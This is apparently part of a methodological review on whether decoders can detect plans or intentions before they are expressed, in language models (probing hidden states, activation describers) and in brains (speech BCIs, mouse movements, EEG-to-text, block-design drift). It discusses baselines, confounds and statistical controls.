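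Suppose first that the model always writes its most probable token, which is called deterministic or greedy decoding. The prompt X then determines both the hidden state h and the later word Y, and information theory gives

I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) = H(Y)

Here I is mutual information, and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone sees the prompt. If a model ends half of a set of couplets with "night" and half with "light", H(Y) is one bit. The prompts contain that whole bit, because running the model on them reproduces every ending. The hidden state can contain at most the same bit.

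Now suppose the model samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. After one prompt, it might write "night" in 60 of 100 runs and "light" in the other 40. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same in all 100 runs, so a probe on it gives the same output each time. A probe that predicts "night" is right 60 times, but it can't identify the 40 exceptions because the random draws that produce them haven't happened yet. In Cui and Andersen's terms, the choice probability is exactly 0.5.

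A probe might still learn that "night" has a 60% chance after this prompt, which would describe the model's tendencies. After the model has written a few words, its hidden states can differ between runs, but so does the text. If one run has reached "and hoped that dawn" and another "and reached to find", a probe that predicts "night" in the first run may only be responding to "dawn". To get different hidden states with identical text, researchers have to intervene, for example by swapping the stored keys and values.

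### What a probe can still show

A hidden state can't add information to the prompt, but it can make information easier to extract. In the reaching task with two rules, for example, the cue and the rule together determine the answer, but a linear classifier can't find it from a prompt that states them separately, because it can't multiply them. If the model has computed their product and stored it in a hidden state, the same kind of classifier gets every case right.

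*Usable information* is a measure of this difference. It depends on which classifiers a researcher is willing to allow:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

V is the set of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average prediction loss that any of them can achieve from the hidden state, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can achieve without it. In the reaching example, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities can do no better than even odds from the cue and rule as separate inputs, so they provide 0 bits of usable information, while their product provides 1 bit. If V included every possible classifier, the hidden state could never provide more usable information than the prompt.

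A successful probe can show that some fact about a model's future output is already easy to extract from the hidden states at a given layer and position. This is less surprising the more easily researchers could have predicted the output without those hidden states.

The simplest baseline is a classifier trained on features of the prompt text, such as individual words, word order and length. If it does as well as the probe, these surface features are enough to predict the answer. A stronger baseline uses a separate text encoder, a network that summarises a passage as a list of numbers. If this matches the probe, as it did in Jung and colleagues' stories for events beyond the next one, general language comprehension may be enough to explain the result. Control tasks with random labels don't replace these comparisons, because they measure how much a probe can memorise, not how well the prompt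 predicts the answer.

A baseline closer to the model being studied uses another model's hidden states, computed from the same prompts. The researcher trains a second probe on those states to predict what the first model will write. The most informative prompts are those after which the two models write different things. Suppose models A and B choose different rhymes for 400 couplets, and a probe on A's states predicts A's rhyme in half of them. If a probe on B's states predicts A's rhyme just as often, the result is no evidence that A's states contain anything specific to A's choice. If the second probe succeeds only a tenth of the time, A's states are more likely to reflect something about how A itself will continue. Model B should be about as capable as A, since a probe on a much stronger model might predict A's choices just because that model's states capture more of the information in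 the prompt.

The last baseline is the model's output scores. When the answer is a single token, the scores may already contain everything the probe found. When the answer is a word several tokens away, the scores at the current position cover only the next token, so the researcher would compare the probe with a classifier trained on those scores to predict the later word. The researcher could also let the model keep writing, which always reveals the later word if decoding is deterministic. A probe's practical advantage is therefore that it can give an answer earlier.

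### A correct verdict behind a wrong answer

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) applied many of these baselines to a logic task. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

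The problems came from 30 logical structures. The researchers trained linear probes on 29 of them and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every structure and choosing the layer by nested cross-validation. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so that 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.964 |
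| Model's score for YES minus its score for NO | 0.887 |
| Probe after removing the premises from the prompt | 0.817 |
| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Separate text encoder | 0.642 |

The probe beat every baseline, but the model's own output scores came close. The model gave YES a higher score than NO in every trial, and the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold for the gap, above which an answer counted as YES. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures left out of the fitting. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore visible without a probe. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

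The probe without premises scored 0.817. It had nothing to deduce from, so that score must come from the conclusions themselves, perhaps because negated sentences tend to sound less plausible. When the invalid conclusions instead used the same words but swapped who did what to whom, its score fell to 0.592, while the full probe scored 0.915. Much of the overall result reflected the conclusion itself, but on these harder items the full probe depended on the premises.

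Probing another model, Phi-3.5-mini, on the same trials gave an even higher score, 0.990. Villuri and colleagues take this to suggest that different models compute the verdict. That makes sense here because validity is a property of the text. In a study of plans, an equally high score from another model would count against the claim that the probe had found something specific to the model under study.

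The probe also didn't predict Qwen3-0.6B's answers. If the probe's output had been the model's intended answer, the model would have written NO in roughly half the trials, but it never did. The hidden states contained the correct verdict, but that verdict did not determine the answer.

The researchers built a second task to prevent a probe from succeeding on the candidate alone. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement of its final position is true. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so a probe could not tell from the statement alone whether it was true. A probe without the path scored 0.500, as intended. With short paths, the full probe scored 0.704 and the output scores 0.587. With longer paths, they scored 0.581 and 0.538, so there was little signal for either to detect. Like the task in which monkeys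 reach away from the cue, this task requires combining two parts of the input, here the path and the statement.

Probes did worse when the models wrote their own conclusions. Villuri and colleagues tried to predict whether each conclusion was correct, using either hidden states or ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When correctness was judged by keywords, the visible features scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two other language models graded more strictly, the visible features scored 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model and the probes 0.818. The tested models often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen in the text without examining hidden states.

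At the position just before the answer, where features of the finished answer are not yet available, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, also beat every probe in the researchers' transfer tests. A probe that appears to detect a coming mistake may only be detecting that the question is hard.

### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a whole paragraph before the model wrote it. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, write up to a million documents, and recorded its hidden states at the blank line before each new paragraph. They used two methods to reconstruct the paragraph from those states. In the first, they copied the hidden states into a second run of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. In the second, they trained a linear map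 on many examples to convert the hidden states into a vector that a separate network could turn back into text.

They scored each reconstruction by its similarity in meaning to the real paragraph, using a text encoder:

| How the text was produced | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with a blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
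| Linear map from hidden states to text | 0.55 |
| Model writing the paragraph again from the full context | 0.82 |
| Real paragraph encoded and decoded again | 0.94 |

Both methods clearly beat the blank prompt, and Pochinkov and colleagues describe the hidden states as about as informative as five tokens of the coming paragraph. However, the hidden states were computed from the original request and the earlier paragraphs, while the blank prompt and the five revealed tokens include neither. The comparison therefore shows that the states retain something about the document. Rewriting from the full context does use the request, but it also uses the same model, so it serves as a ceiling.

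The requests typically specified a type of document, a title, a list of topics and an approximate length, so a reader who had seen only the request could often guess the subject of the next paragraph but not its details. The linear map showed a similar pattern. Its text was in a related field or closer in 76% of cases, compared with 51% for a blank prompt plus ten revealed tokens, but it matched details with some supporting facts in only 3% of cases. Copying the hidden states matched details at that level in 15% of cases, and revealing five tokens did so in 17%.

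Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about text the model hasn't written yet. They acknowledge that a complex probe could infer a plan that isn't there. But a model that only retained the title would meet their definition whenever the title helped predict the next paragraph.

Another of their experiments used Gemma 2 9B and pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Text generated from copied hidden states had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 when the states came from before the paragraph break, 0.48 when they came from the break and 0.65 when they came from after it. A constant memory of both topics would not easily explain the jump. But the model has to begin the new paragraph at the break, so it needs the topic to choose the next word. We would expect this result from breadcrumbs, and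 Pochinkov and colleagues call the model relatively short-sighted.

Their main comparisons don't include a separate encoder that reads the request and the earlier paragraphs, or the hidden states of another model given the same text. The same kind of linear map could be trained on either one, using the same documents. If either also reached a similarity of about 0.55, the original result would reveal little about Llama's plans.

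The comparison would be more informative if the request left the next topic open. A researcher could list six topics in random order and ask the model for a paragraph on each, in any order. At each blank line, the probe would have to predict which remaining topic the model will write about next. A text-only classifier could test whether simple habits, such as following the list, explain the probe's accuracy, and a probe on another model's hidden states would show how predictable the choice is from the text. The model's next-token scores are also an essential baseline, because the first word of a paragraph often reveals its topic. To prevent this, the researcher could have every paragraph open with "The next topic is" and place the probe at the blank line before it.

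## Is the signal leaking in from the body, the microphone or the decoder?

A decoder can predict a word correctly without using any brain activity. When a person speaks, their voice shakes the recording cables, and the decoder may pick up the sound of the word instead of the neural activity behind it. Small body movements and language patterns the decoder has learned can also raise its accuracy. All of these leaks have counterparts in language models.

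### The voice in the recording

Many speech decoders rely on high-gamma activity, fast electrical fluctuations at about 70 to 150 cycles per second (Hz) that tend to strengthen when nearby neurons fire more. The pitch of the human voice falls in much the same range. *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals during speech* (Roussel and colleagues, 2020) reports significant contamination by sound in recordings from three of five research centres. Using high-gamma activity dramatically improved a linear decoder of speech sounds in one heavily contaminated recording, but helped very little in another recording with no significant contamination.

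Roussel and colleagues reproduced the effect without a brain and concluded that sound waves were vibrating cables and connectors, which turned the vibration into electrical noise. Peterson, Vissani and colleagues (2024), in *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts*, add that the metal frame holding a patient's head during some brain operations may worsen the noise, because it can resonate with vibrations from the larynx.

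A correlation between the recording and the sound is not enough to reveal a leak. Real speech-related activity also rises when someone starts talking and falls when they stop. Roussel and colleagues therefore look for a more specific match, which Angrick, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface in an individual*, call the contamination index. Researchers measure how the power at each frequency changes over time, in both the sound and the neural recording. They then correlate every sound frequency with every neural frequency and average the correlations for matching frequencies:

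index = (C₁₁ + C₂₂ + … + Cₙₙ) / n

C₁₁ is the correlation between the sound and the neural recording at the first frequency, C₂₂ at the second, and so on. Suppose there are only three frequencies, 80, 120 and 160 Hz. The correlations at matching frequencies are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the rest are 0.1. The index is the average of the matching correlations, 0.5. If the researchers shuffle the rows and columns of the table so that no frequency lines up with itself, the index falls to 0.1. They repeat the shuffle many times, and if it rarely produces an index as high as the real one, the recording is probably contaminated. This is because sound that shakes a cable can add its own frequencies to the recording, while there is no obvious reason why the activity of neurons that help control speech would match the sound frequency by frequency.

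Some brain activity does follow the frequency of a sound. This frequency-following response comes from the brainstem, and audiologists record it through electrodes on the scalp. Massachusetts General Hospital warns that a vibrating cable would produce the same signal during speech. It suggests two further checks. One is to record from connector pins that have no electrode attached, since a signal there can't have come from the brain. The other is to measure vibration directly with sensors.

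Later speech studies often include the index as a routine check. In *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding*, Duraivel, Rahimpour and colleagues (2023) recorded four people during brain surgery. They found no significant contamination in the frequencies they used for decoding, though one person's recordings contained some above 200 Hz. *Direct speech reconstruction from sensorimotor brain activity with optimized deep learning models* includes a similar analysis.

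Angrick and colleagues used the contamination test on recordings from a man with ALS who could still say single words clearly. Their system turned his brain activity into synthetic speech, and listeners identified 80% of the words from a list of six. One channel was probably contaminated on three recording days, so they replaced its signal with the average of its neighbours. They then concluded that no sound had interfered with the recordings. That conclusion is too strong, because the test could have missed a small leak. They also write that the test let them reject the null hypothesis, but the null hypothesis is that there is no contamination, so they presumably mean that they could not reject it.

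Timing provides another check, because a leak through a cable would be almost immediate. *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex* found that brain activity in people watching a film correlated with the soundtrack only at a delay of up to 300 milliseconds.

Wandelt and colleagues found that their electrodes in the arm and hand area did not distinguish the words. They treat this as evidence against a sound leak, because they would have expected a leak to affect every channel. But Peterson and colleagues found that contamination varies widely between channels with no clear spatial pattern, so clean electrodes in one region are only moderate evidence that those in another are clean. For inner speech, the better argument against a leak is that the microphone detected no sound.

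The variation between channels also makes the leak harder to remove. Researchers often clean recordings by subtracting the average of all channels from each one, but this works poorly when the noise differs between channels. Peterson and colleagues instead find the weighted combinations of channels most closely synchronised with the microphone and remove only those. In real recordings, this reduced the number of contaminated electrodes while preserving speech-related activity.

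Contamination is also a practical problem for people who are losing their voice, because a decoder that has learned to use the leaked sound will fail when they can no longer make any. Angrick and colleagues compare such a decoder to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people watching.

In a language model, a mistake in the experiment can leak the answer into the recorded hidden states. Researchers often let a model finish its text, then run the whole text through it again and save the hidden states. The state at a couplet's line break can't contain anything copied from "night" eight tokens later. But if an indexing error makes the probe read the state at "night", the probe will identify the word almost perfectly. An exact test for this error is to replace everything after the line break with random words and run the text again. The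 hidden state that the probe reads should not change, apart from rounding.

### Fidgeting during the wait

The delayed-reach task relies on the animal staying still while it waits. Lara and colleagues confirmed that arm muscles were nearly inactive during the wait, but that is weak evidence that the face and posture were still too. A waiting animal may twitch, shift its weight or move its jaw, and those movements also produce brain activity.

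In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a mouse's brain activity its movements could explain. Mice heard clicks or saw flashes on one side, waited a second and then licked a spout on that side for water. The researchers imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and tracked the mice with two cameras and several other sensors.

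They used a linear model to predict neural activity from three groups of measurements: task events, such as the stimulus and the mouse's choice; instructed movements, such as licking; and uninstructed movements, such as whisking, which the task didn't require. They first tested each group alone. Then they shuffled one group at a time within the full model to see how much of the model's accuracy depended on information that only that group provided.

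| Measurements | Variance explained alone | Variance only this group explained |
|---|---|---|
| Task events | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

The full model explained 41.2% of the variance. Task events alone explained 17.6%, but the movement measurements could account for all but 2.9 percentage points of that. A researcher who recorded only the stimulus and the choice would probably have attributed the whole 17.6% to the task.

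Averaging over many trials removes the effect of uninstructed movements only if they happen at random times, and many of them happened at consistent points in the trial. Their timing became more consistent as the mice learned the task, so the confound is worse in highly trained animals, which most studies of preparation use.

Musall and colleagues also looked at single neurons in the anterolateral motor cortex, an area that helps mice plan and control licking. Average activity there rose smoothly from the stimulus until the lick, much as we would expect if a plan were building up. When the researchers split the rise into parts, they found that it was the sum of several processes. The contribution of the task levelled off during the wait, while the contribution of uninstructed movements grew. The contribution of instructed movements began to grow about 350 milliseconds before the response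 period.

Some neurons had similar average activity for different reasons. One followed the task and another followed uninstructed movements, and Musall and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had filmed the mice. But the video may also reflect internal states such as alertness, so some of the activity that the model attributed to movement may have come from those states. They think this can't explain most of the result, because different movements predicted different patterns of activity in different areas.

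### Predicting a choice from video

A movement during the wait is most misleading when it depends on what the animal is about to do. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, tested for this in recordings of more than 50,000 neurons in 28 mice. A high or low tone told the mouse to lick left or right after a wait of 1.2 seconds. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the lick's direction from video of the mouse's face and paws, and scored it on the same scale as Villuri and colleagues' probes, where guessing scores 0.5.

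Before the tone, the score was 0.51, almost exactly chance. It averaged 0.66 from the second half of the tone until the end of the wait, and reached 0.99 after the go signal. So the mice's movements often revealed their choice before they licked. The mice differed a great deal. Some moved more before left licks and others before right ones, and in some sessions the choice could not be predicted from the video. One mouse kept still before left licks on one day and swung a paw before them on the next.

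Wang and colleagues separated the choice from the movement by using trials in which the two did not match. In one session, a mouse correctly licked left 181 times, but on 70 of those trials the video classifier predicted a lick to the right. If a neuron fires the same way on all 181 trials, and differently when the mouse licks right, its activity tracks the choice. If its activity on the 70 trials resembles its activity on other trials where the classifier predicted a right lick, it tracks the movement.

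Every area had both kinds of neuron, in different proportions. Neurons that followed the choice outnumbered those that followed uninstructed movements by 4.8 to 1 in the anterolateral motor cortex, but by only 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls the face and mouth more directly. This is good evidence that fidgeting explains only some of the activity during the wait. But the cameras could have missed changes in posture or movements of the back legs, so some neurons that seemed to follow the choice may have followed an unmeasured movement.

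Researchers can also look for separate subspaces. *Mapping neural subspace dynamics onto the structure* describes a model in which "movement-potent" activity relates to movements and "movement-null" activity to internal processes. This extends the null-space idea from the muscles of one arm to movement more generally. Michael Economo's team at Boston University, including Munib Hasnain and Jaclyn Birnbaum, developed a way to determine when cognitive and movement-related activity are separable, and to isolate each when they are. Markey reports in *A groundbreaking study explores the interplay of neural dynamics* that the team re-examined well-known findings on action planning and found that signals long associated with the urgency of an action had nothing to do with urgency. Signals for perceptual decisions did exist separately from movement, but earlier work had misidentified them.

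### Can thought and movement be separated?

Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Center for the Unknown, thinks controlling for every possible movement may be "a fool's errand". The Transmitter's *Facial movements telegraph cognition in mice* describes the study behind this view, in which mice chose between two places to look for sugar water. Their faces moved in ways too subtle for people to see, and the movements reflected how many times a mouse had failed at a site and how valuable the site seemed. The movements even reflected quantities that the mouse was tracking but not using in its current strategy.

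In this case the brain activity seems to have come first. The researchers could decode the same quantities earlier from the secondary motor cortex than from the face. When they silenced that area, the mice's movements changed at once, and the quantities became harder to decode from the face. If thinking about a choice makes a mouse's face move, subtracting all brain activity that correlates with facial movement will also remove much of the activity involved in thinking. Finding nothing left after the subtraction therefore doesn't show that the mouse was only moving.

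Some information remained in the face after the silencing, so this area is not the only source. Carsen Stringer, who helped develop the software behind the analysis, suggests looking beyond the cortex.

Mainen's objection is strongest when a thought and a movement always occur together. If a mouse swings its paw before every left lick and never before a right one, there are no trials in which thought and movement are mismatched, and Wang and colleagues' method can't be used. But their recordings included many mismatched trials, and several mice performed well without any revealing movements. Whether researchers can separate thought from movement therefore depends on the animal and the task, and they can check only by filming the animal.

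How much body movement affects the neural signal also depends on the species and brain area. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports a result quite unlike those from mice. But *Inferring internal states across mice and monkeys using facial features* predicted reaction times in both species from the face before the stimulus appeared. Without video of the monkeys in older delayed-reach experiments, nobody can say how much their fidgeting contributed to the recorded signal.

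### Words the model has already written

A language model has no body, but it produces output while it is supposedly still planning. By the time it has written "and hoped that dawn would end the", a reader can guess "night" without seeing any hidden states. A probe trained at that position may likewise be predicting the word from the preceding text. The problem is worst when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning may state the answer. A probe on the last sentence of the reasoning could then score almost perfectly by detecting a word already in the text.

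A researcher can use the written words for the same purpose as the video by comparing the probe with a text-only classifier at each position. If the probe does much better than the classifier at the line break and the gap closes as the line fills up, written clues probably don't explain the probe's early success. If both start near chance and improve together, written clues probably explain the probe's improvement.

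Researchers can also test a probe on cases where the text so far suggests one ending and the model writes another. Suppose a model ends 500 couplets with "night" and 500 with "light", and a classifier using the words written so far predicts 700 of the endings correctly. A probe that relies on the same words will usually be wrong on the other 300. If the probe is right on 200 of them, it is using something the classifier missed, although that could be a subtler clue in the text.

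Mainen's objection also applies. In backward planning, the model chooses "dawn" partly because it is going to write "night", so the early words express the plan, like the mouse's facial movements. A researcher who discards everything the early words predict will also discard the best evidence for this kind of planning.

A researcher could avoid this problem by starting the second line of every couplet with the same neutral words, such as "and then she saw the", and training the probe on the hidden state at "the". Because those words are identical in every couplet, they give no clue to the ending. The first line still contains clues, so it needs its own controls. The supplied words may also not fit what the model was going to write, causing it to change its original plan. Comparing the endings with and without the supplied words would show how often this happens.

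### When the decoder already knows the language

The language model inside a sentence decoder can produce fluent English whatever the recording contains. This risk is greatest with EEG because signals recorded through the scalp are weak and noisy.

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo and colleagues (2024) tested this with two changes. The first concerned teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but some researchers had also used it when measuring accuracy. If the true sentence is "I need good music", the decoder receives "I need good" before predicting the last word, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong.

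Scores with teacher forcing were at least three times as high as scores without it. When the decoders had to continue from their own words, they often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading.

The other change was to replace the EEG with random numbers. Jo and colleagues trained some decoders on real EEG and others on noise, then tested each kind on both. All the combinations gave similar results. A decoder trained only on real EEG might fail on noise simply because the input was unfamiliar, whereas one trained on noise is a fair baseline, because it can learn which sentences are common in the data set but nothing about the brain. The decoders trained on real EEG did about as well as this baseline, which suggests that they had learned almost nothing from the EEG.

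A simple formula separates what the recording contributes from what the earlier words contribute:

information from the recording = log₂ [p(word | recording, earlier words) / p(word | earlier words)]

Researchers can measure what the recording contributes by how much it raises the probability that the decoder gives to the correct word. Suppose the correct word after "I need good" is "music", and the decoder gives it a probability of 20% without the recording and 40% with it. The recording has doubled the probability, which counts as one bit. After "once upon a", the decoder might give "time" 95% with or without the recording. It would nearly always be right, but the recording would contribute nothing. Researchers would average the contribution over all the words in the test.

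*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several well-known systems still depend on teacher forcing because their output without it isn't useful enough to assess. The paper on one of them, DeWave, justifies teacher forcing as a way to stop errors from accumulating. That is a reasonable aim, but teacher forcing changes the task from decoding a sentence to guessing each next word from the correct preceding words.

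*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the standards that Jo and colleagues went on to propose. Researchers should compare EEG with noise of the same dimensions, test without teacher forcing, and show that a decoder does significantly better with EEG than with noise before saying that it has learned from EEG. They should also report the size of the difference and its uncertainty.

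Doing better than noise still shows only that something in the recording helps. In a reading task, that something could be eye movements, which produce large electrical signals on the scalp. A stricter baseline is real EEG from the same person reading a different sentence, which preserves everything about the recording except its connection to the right words. Kunz and colleagues instead reduced the problem by limiting the language model in their counting task to number words chosen independently.

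### Tools that describe hidden states in words

Some interpretability tools do for language models what these decoders try to do for brains. A second language model, which can be a copy of the model under study, receives one of that model's hidden states and describes what the state contains. The output is easier to read than a probe's scores, and it isn't limited to a list of answers chosen in advance. Pochinkov and colleagues use two methods to reconstruct a paragraph, and both work roughly this way.

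Such a describer can describe a convincing plan without finding one in the model. Given a hidden state from the end of "She felt a sudden sense of fright", it might report that the model intends to rhyme with "night". It could have read this from the hidden state, but it could also have recovered only the word "fright" and generated the rhyme itself, or produced "night" because many poems contain it.

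*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that describers could succeed on the benchmarks used in earlier work without access to the hidden states of the model under study. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describer's own knowledge rather than that of the other model. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a describer is reading anything beyond the prompt.

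The controls for EEG decoders carry over with small changes. The researcher replaces the describer's input and scores its answers in the same way:

| Input to the describer | What an equally high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Noise with the same size and spread as real hidden states | The describer is guessing from its knowledge of language |
| A hidden state from another prompt | It is using something common to all the prompts, such as their being poems |
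| The prompt alone, as text | It can work out the likely continuation for itself |

If the describer needs training, a separate one should be trained on each kind of input, as Jo and colleagues did when they trained separate decoders on noise. The scoring should also avoid teacher forcing, in which the describer receives the model's real text up to each word and has to add only the next one. A describer scored that way would look accurate for the same reason that the EEG decoders did.

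Suppose a describer names the right ending for 60% of couplets when given real hidden states, 58% when given only the prompt, 8% when given shuffled states and 5% when given noise. It is clearly using the hidden states, since it rarely names the right ending from shuffled states or noise. But it does hardly better with the real states than with the prompt alone, so it may only be recovering the prompt from the hidden states and then finishing the couplet itself.

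The couplets that the describer gets wrong from the prompt alone are more informative. If the describer would have guessed "light" but the model under study wrote "night", a correct description is harder to explain as the describer's own guess. The description could still be right by luck, because there are few common rhymes for "fright". A fair test therefore compares it with the describer's second guess from the prompt alone. If the second guess is right for 25% of these couplets and the description from the hidden state is right for 27%, the hidden state has added very little.

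A researcher could also give the model under study information that the describer doesn't have. For example, they could train the model to end every couplet about fear with an unlikely word, such as "kite", and leave the describer unchanged. If the describer then predicts "kite" from the hidden state at the line break, it can't have got the word from the prompt or from its general knowledge of poetry. Wandelt and colleagues' two invented words are useful for a similar reason, since knowing English wouldn't help a decoder guess them.

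Describers can sometimes pass a test of this kind. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about hidden states. It could recover facts that another model had learned in additional training, even when those facts were absent from the prompt. This answers the objection that describers only repeat the prompt or their own knowledge. But recovering a learned fact doesn't show that a describer can detect a word the model is about to write. To test for plans, the researcher would also need to use prompts that mention fear but call for a different ending, and check that the describer stops predicting "kite" when the model isn't going to write it.

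## How do overfitting and correlated trials create false intentions?

A decoder can also appear to find an intention in data that contain no trace of one. Suppose a person chooses left or right 40 times, and a decoder predicts each choice from brain activity that has nothing to do with it. Each prediction is then a coin toss, and the probability of getting at least k right is

P(at least k correct) = [C(40, k) + C(40, k + 1) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰

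Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of 40. The probability of getting at least 25 correct by chance is 7.7%, and the probability of getting at least 26 is 4.0%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, so the decoder needs 26 correct answers, or 65%, before they call it better than chance.

The threshold also depends on how often each answer occurs. Scherer (2019), in *Thought-based interaction*, gives the example of 20 trials of one kind and 60 of another, where a decoder that always gives the more common answer is right 75% of the time. When a formula doesn't fit the design, researchers can use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis many times, then count how often the decoder scores at least as well on the shuffled data as on the real data.

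### The best of 32 layers

Now suppose a researcher probes a model with 32 layers to predict whether each of 40 couplets will end in "night" or "light", and reports only the best layer. If the layers were independent and none contained any information about the ending, the probability that at least one would reach 26 correct is

1 − (1 − 0.040)³² ≈ 0.73

Real layers are correlated, because each one adds to the output of the layer below. A probe that succeeds by chance at layer 17 will probably do so at layer 18 too, so the true risk is lower than 73%. If all 32 probes made identical predictions, the risk would be 4%. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) reanalysed results from 15 language models and treated their layers as equivalent to between 4.0 and 44.5 independent ones. Even four independent layers would raise the risk to 15%.

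One remedy is to divide the 5% by 32 and require each layer to pass the stricter threshold, which here means 30 correct out of 40. This is safe, but when layers are correlated it is stricter than necessary and can miss a real signal.

Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by keeping the test data out of the choice of layer. The researcher sets aside four couplets, repeatedly trains probes on some of the other 36 and checks them on the rest, and picks the layer that does best. They then train a new probe at that layer on all 36 and test it on the four. They do this ten times, with a different four each time, so that every couplet is tested once. A layer may still do best among the 36 by luck, but the four test couplets played no part in choosing it, so if there is no signal, the expected accuracy on them is again 50%.

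The same applies to every other choice, including the token position and the probe's settings. Selection matters most when there is little data and the signal is weak. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where the signal was strong, they selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds for the smallest model, and their scores with and without nesting agreed to within 0.001.

Nested cross-validation works only if the test trials are independent of the training trials. In several well-known brain studies they weren't.

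### Imagined words in blocks

In 2006, Marek Wester built a system that seemed to recognise imagined words from EEG. Porbadnigk, Wester and colleagues (2009) tested whether it really did in *EEG-Based Speech Recognition*. They recorded 21 people as they imagined saying "alpha", "bravo", "charlie", "delta" and "echo", 20 times each. Only the order of the words changed between sessions, and participants kept the same EEG cap on. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

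| Order of the words | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blocks of 20 repetitions | 45.50% |
| Blocks of 5 repetitions | 22.10% |
| Random | 19.48% |
| All five words in turn, repeated 20 times | 18.09% |

EEG signals drift over minutes for reasons unrelated to words. If one electrode averages 10 units while the participant imagines "alpha" and 14 units ten minutes later during "echo", a decoder can distinguish the two words just by detecting whether a trial was recorded early or late. Cross-validation doesn't reveal this error, because each test trial comes from the same few minutes as 19 training trials with the same label.

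The participants suggested instead that they could concentrate better when the same word was repeated. If so, blocks of five should also have helped, but accuracy there was close to chance. The decoder's mistakes also fitted the drift explanation. It confused words from neighbouring blocks more often than words from distant ones, even when the researchers changed the order of the blocks.

Porbadnigk and colleagues also trained the decoder on one session of blocks and tested it on another from the same person, and accuracy fell to chance. This test was less informative, because the fall could be explained by drift or by any other difference between sessions that obscured a real signal. They conclude that the original system had probably recognised the time of recording, but they do not rule out that EEG could reveal an imagined word.

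### Pictures in blocks

In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could tell from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy where chance was 2.5%. Each of the six participants had seen 50 pictures of each kind, with all the pictures of one kind shown in a single 25-second block. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Training on the test set?* that the decoder had learned to recognise the blocks.

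Li and colleagues found that a decoder could reach over 90% accuracy from a single millisecond of EEG, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. The brain's response to a picture changes from moment to moment, so a decoder that relied on it should have needed more than one millisecond. When they trained decoders on five of the six people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%. As with Porbadnigk's sessions, this drop alone proves little, because a real signal may also differ between people.

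Their most convincing test used new recordings in which pictures of all kinds appeared in random order. Decoders trained to identify the object performed at chance. The researchers then gave every picture in a block the same arbitrary label, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% for some decoders. Those labels had no connection with what the person saw, so the decoders could only have been recognising the block. The new recordings came from only one person.

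Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, conceded part of the criticism, acknowledging that the original analysis had not filtered out slow signals and that these had inflated its accuracy. With proper filtering, they still got about 50% accuracy. They attributed Li and colleagues' results largely to sessions that lasted more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original experiment. They suggested that a bored participant's brain might have produced little except drift in such long sessions.

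They also tested decoders on the ten-second blank screens between blocks. Drift should have continued through these blanks, so a decoder that relied on it should have assigned each one to the block before or after. Accuracy was only slightly above chance. This is some evidence that drift was weaker in their data, though a decoder trained on brain activity during pictures might fail on blanks for other reasons.

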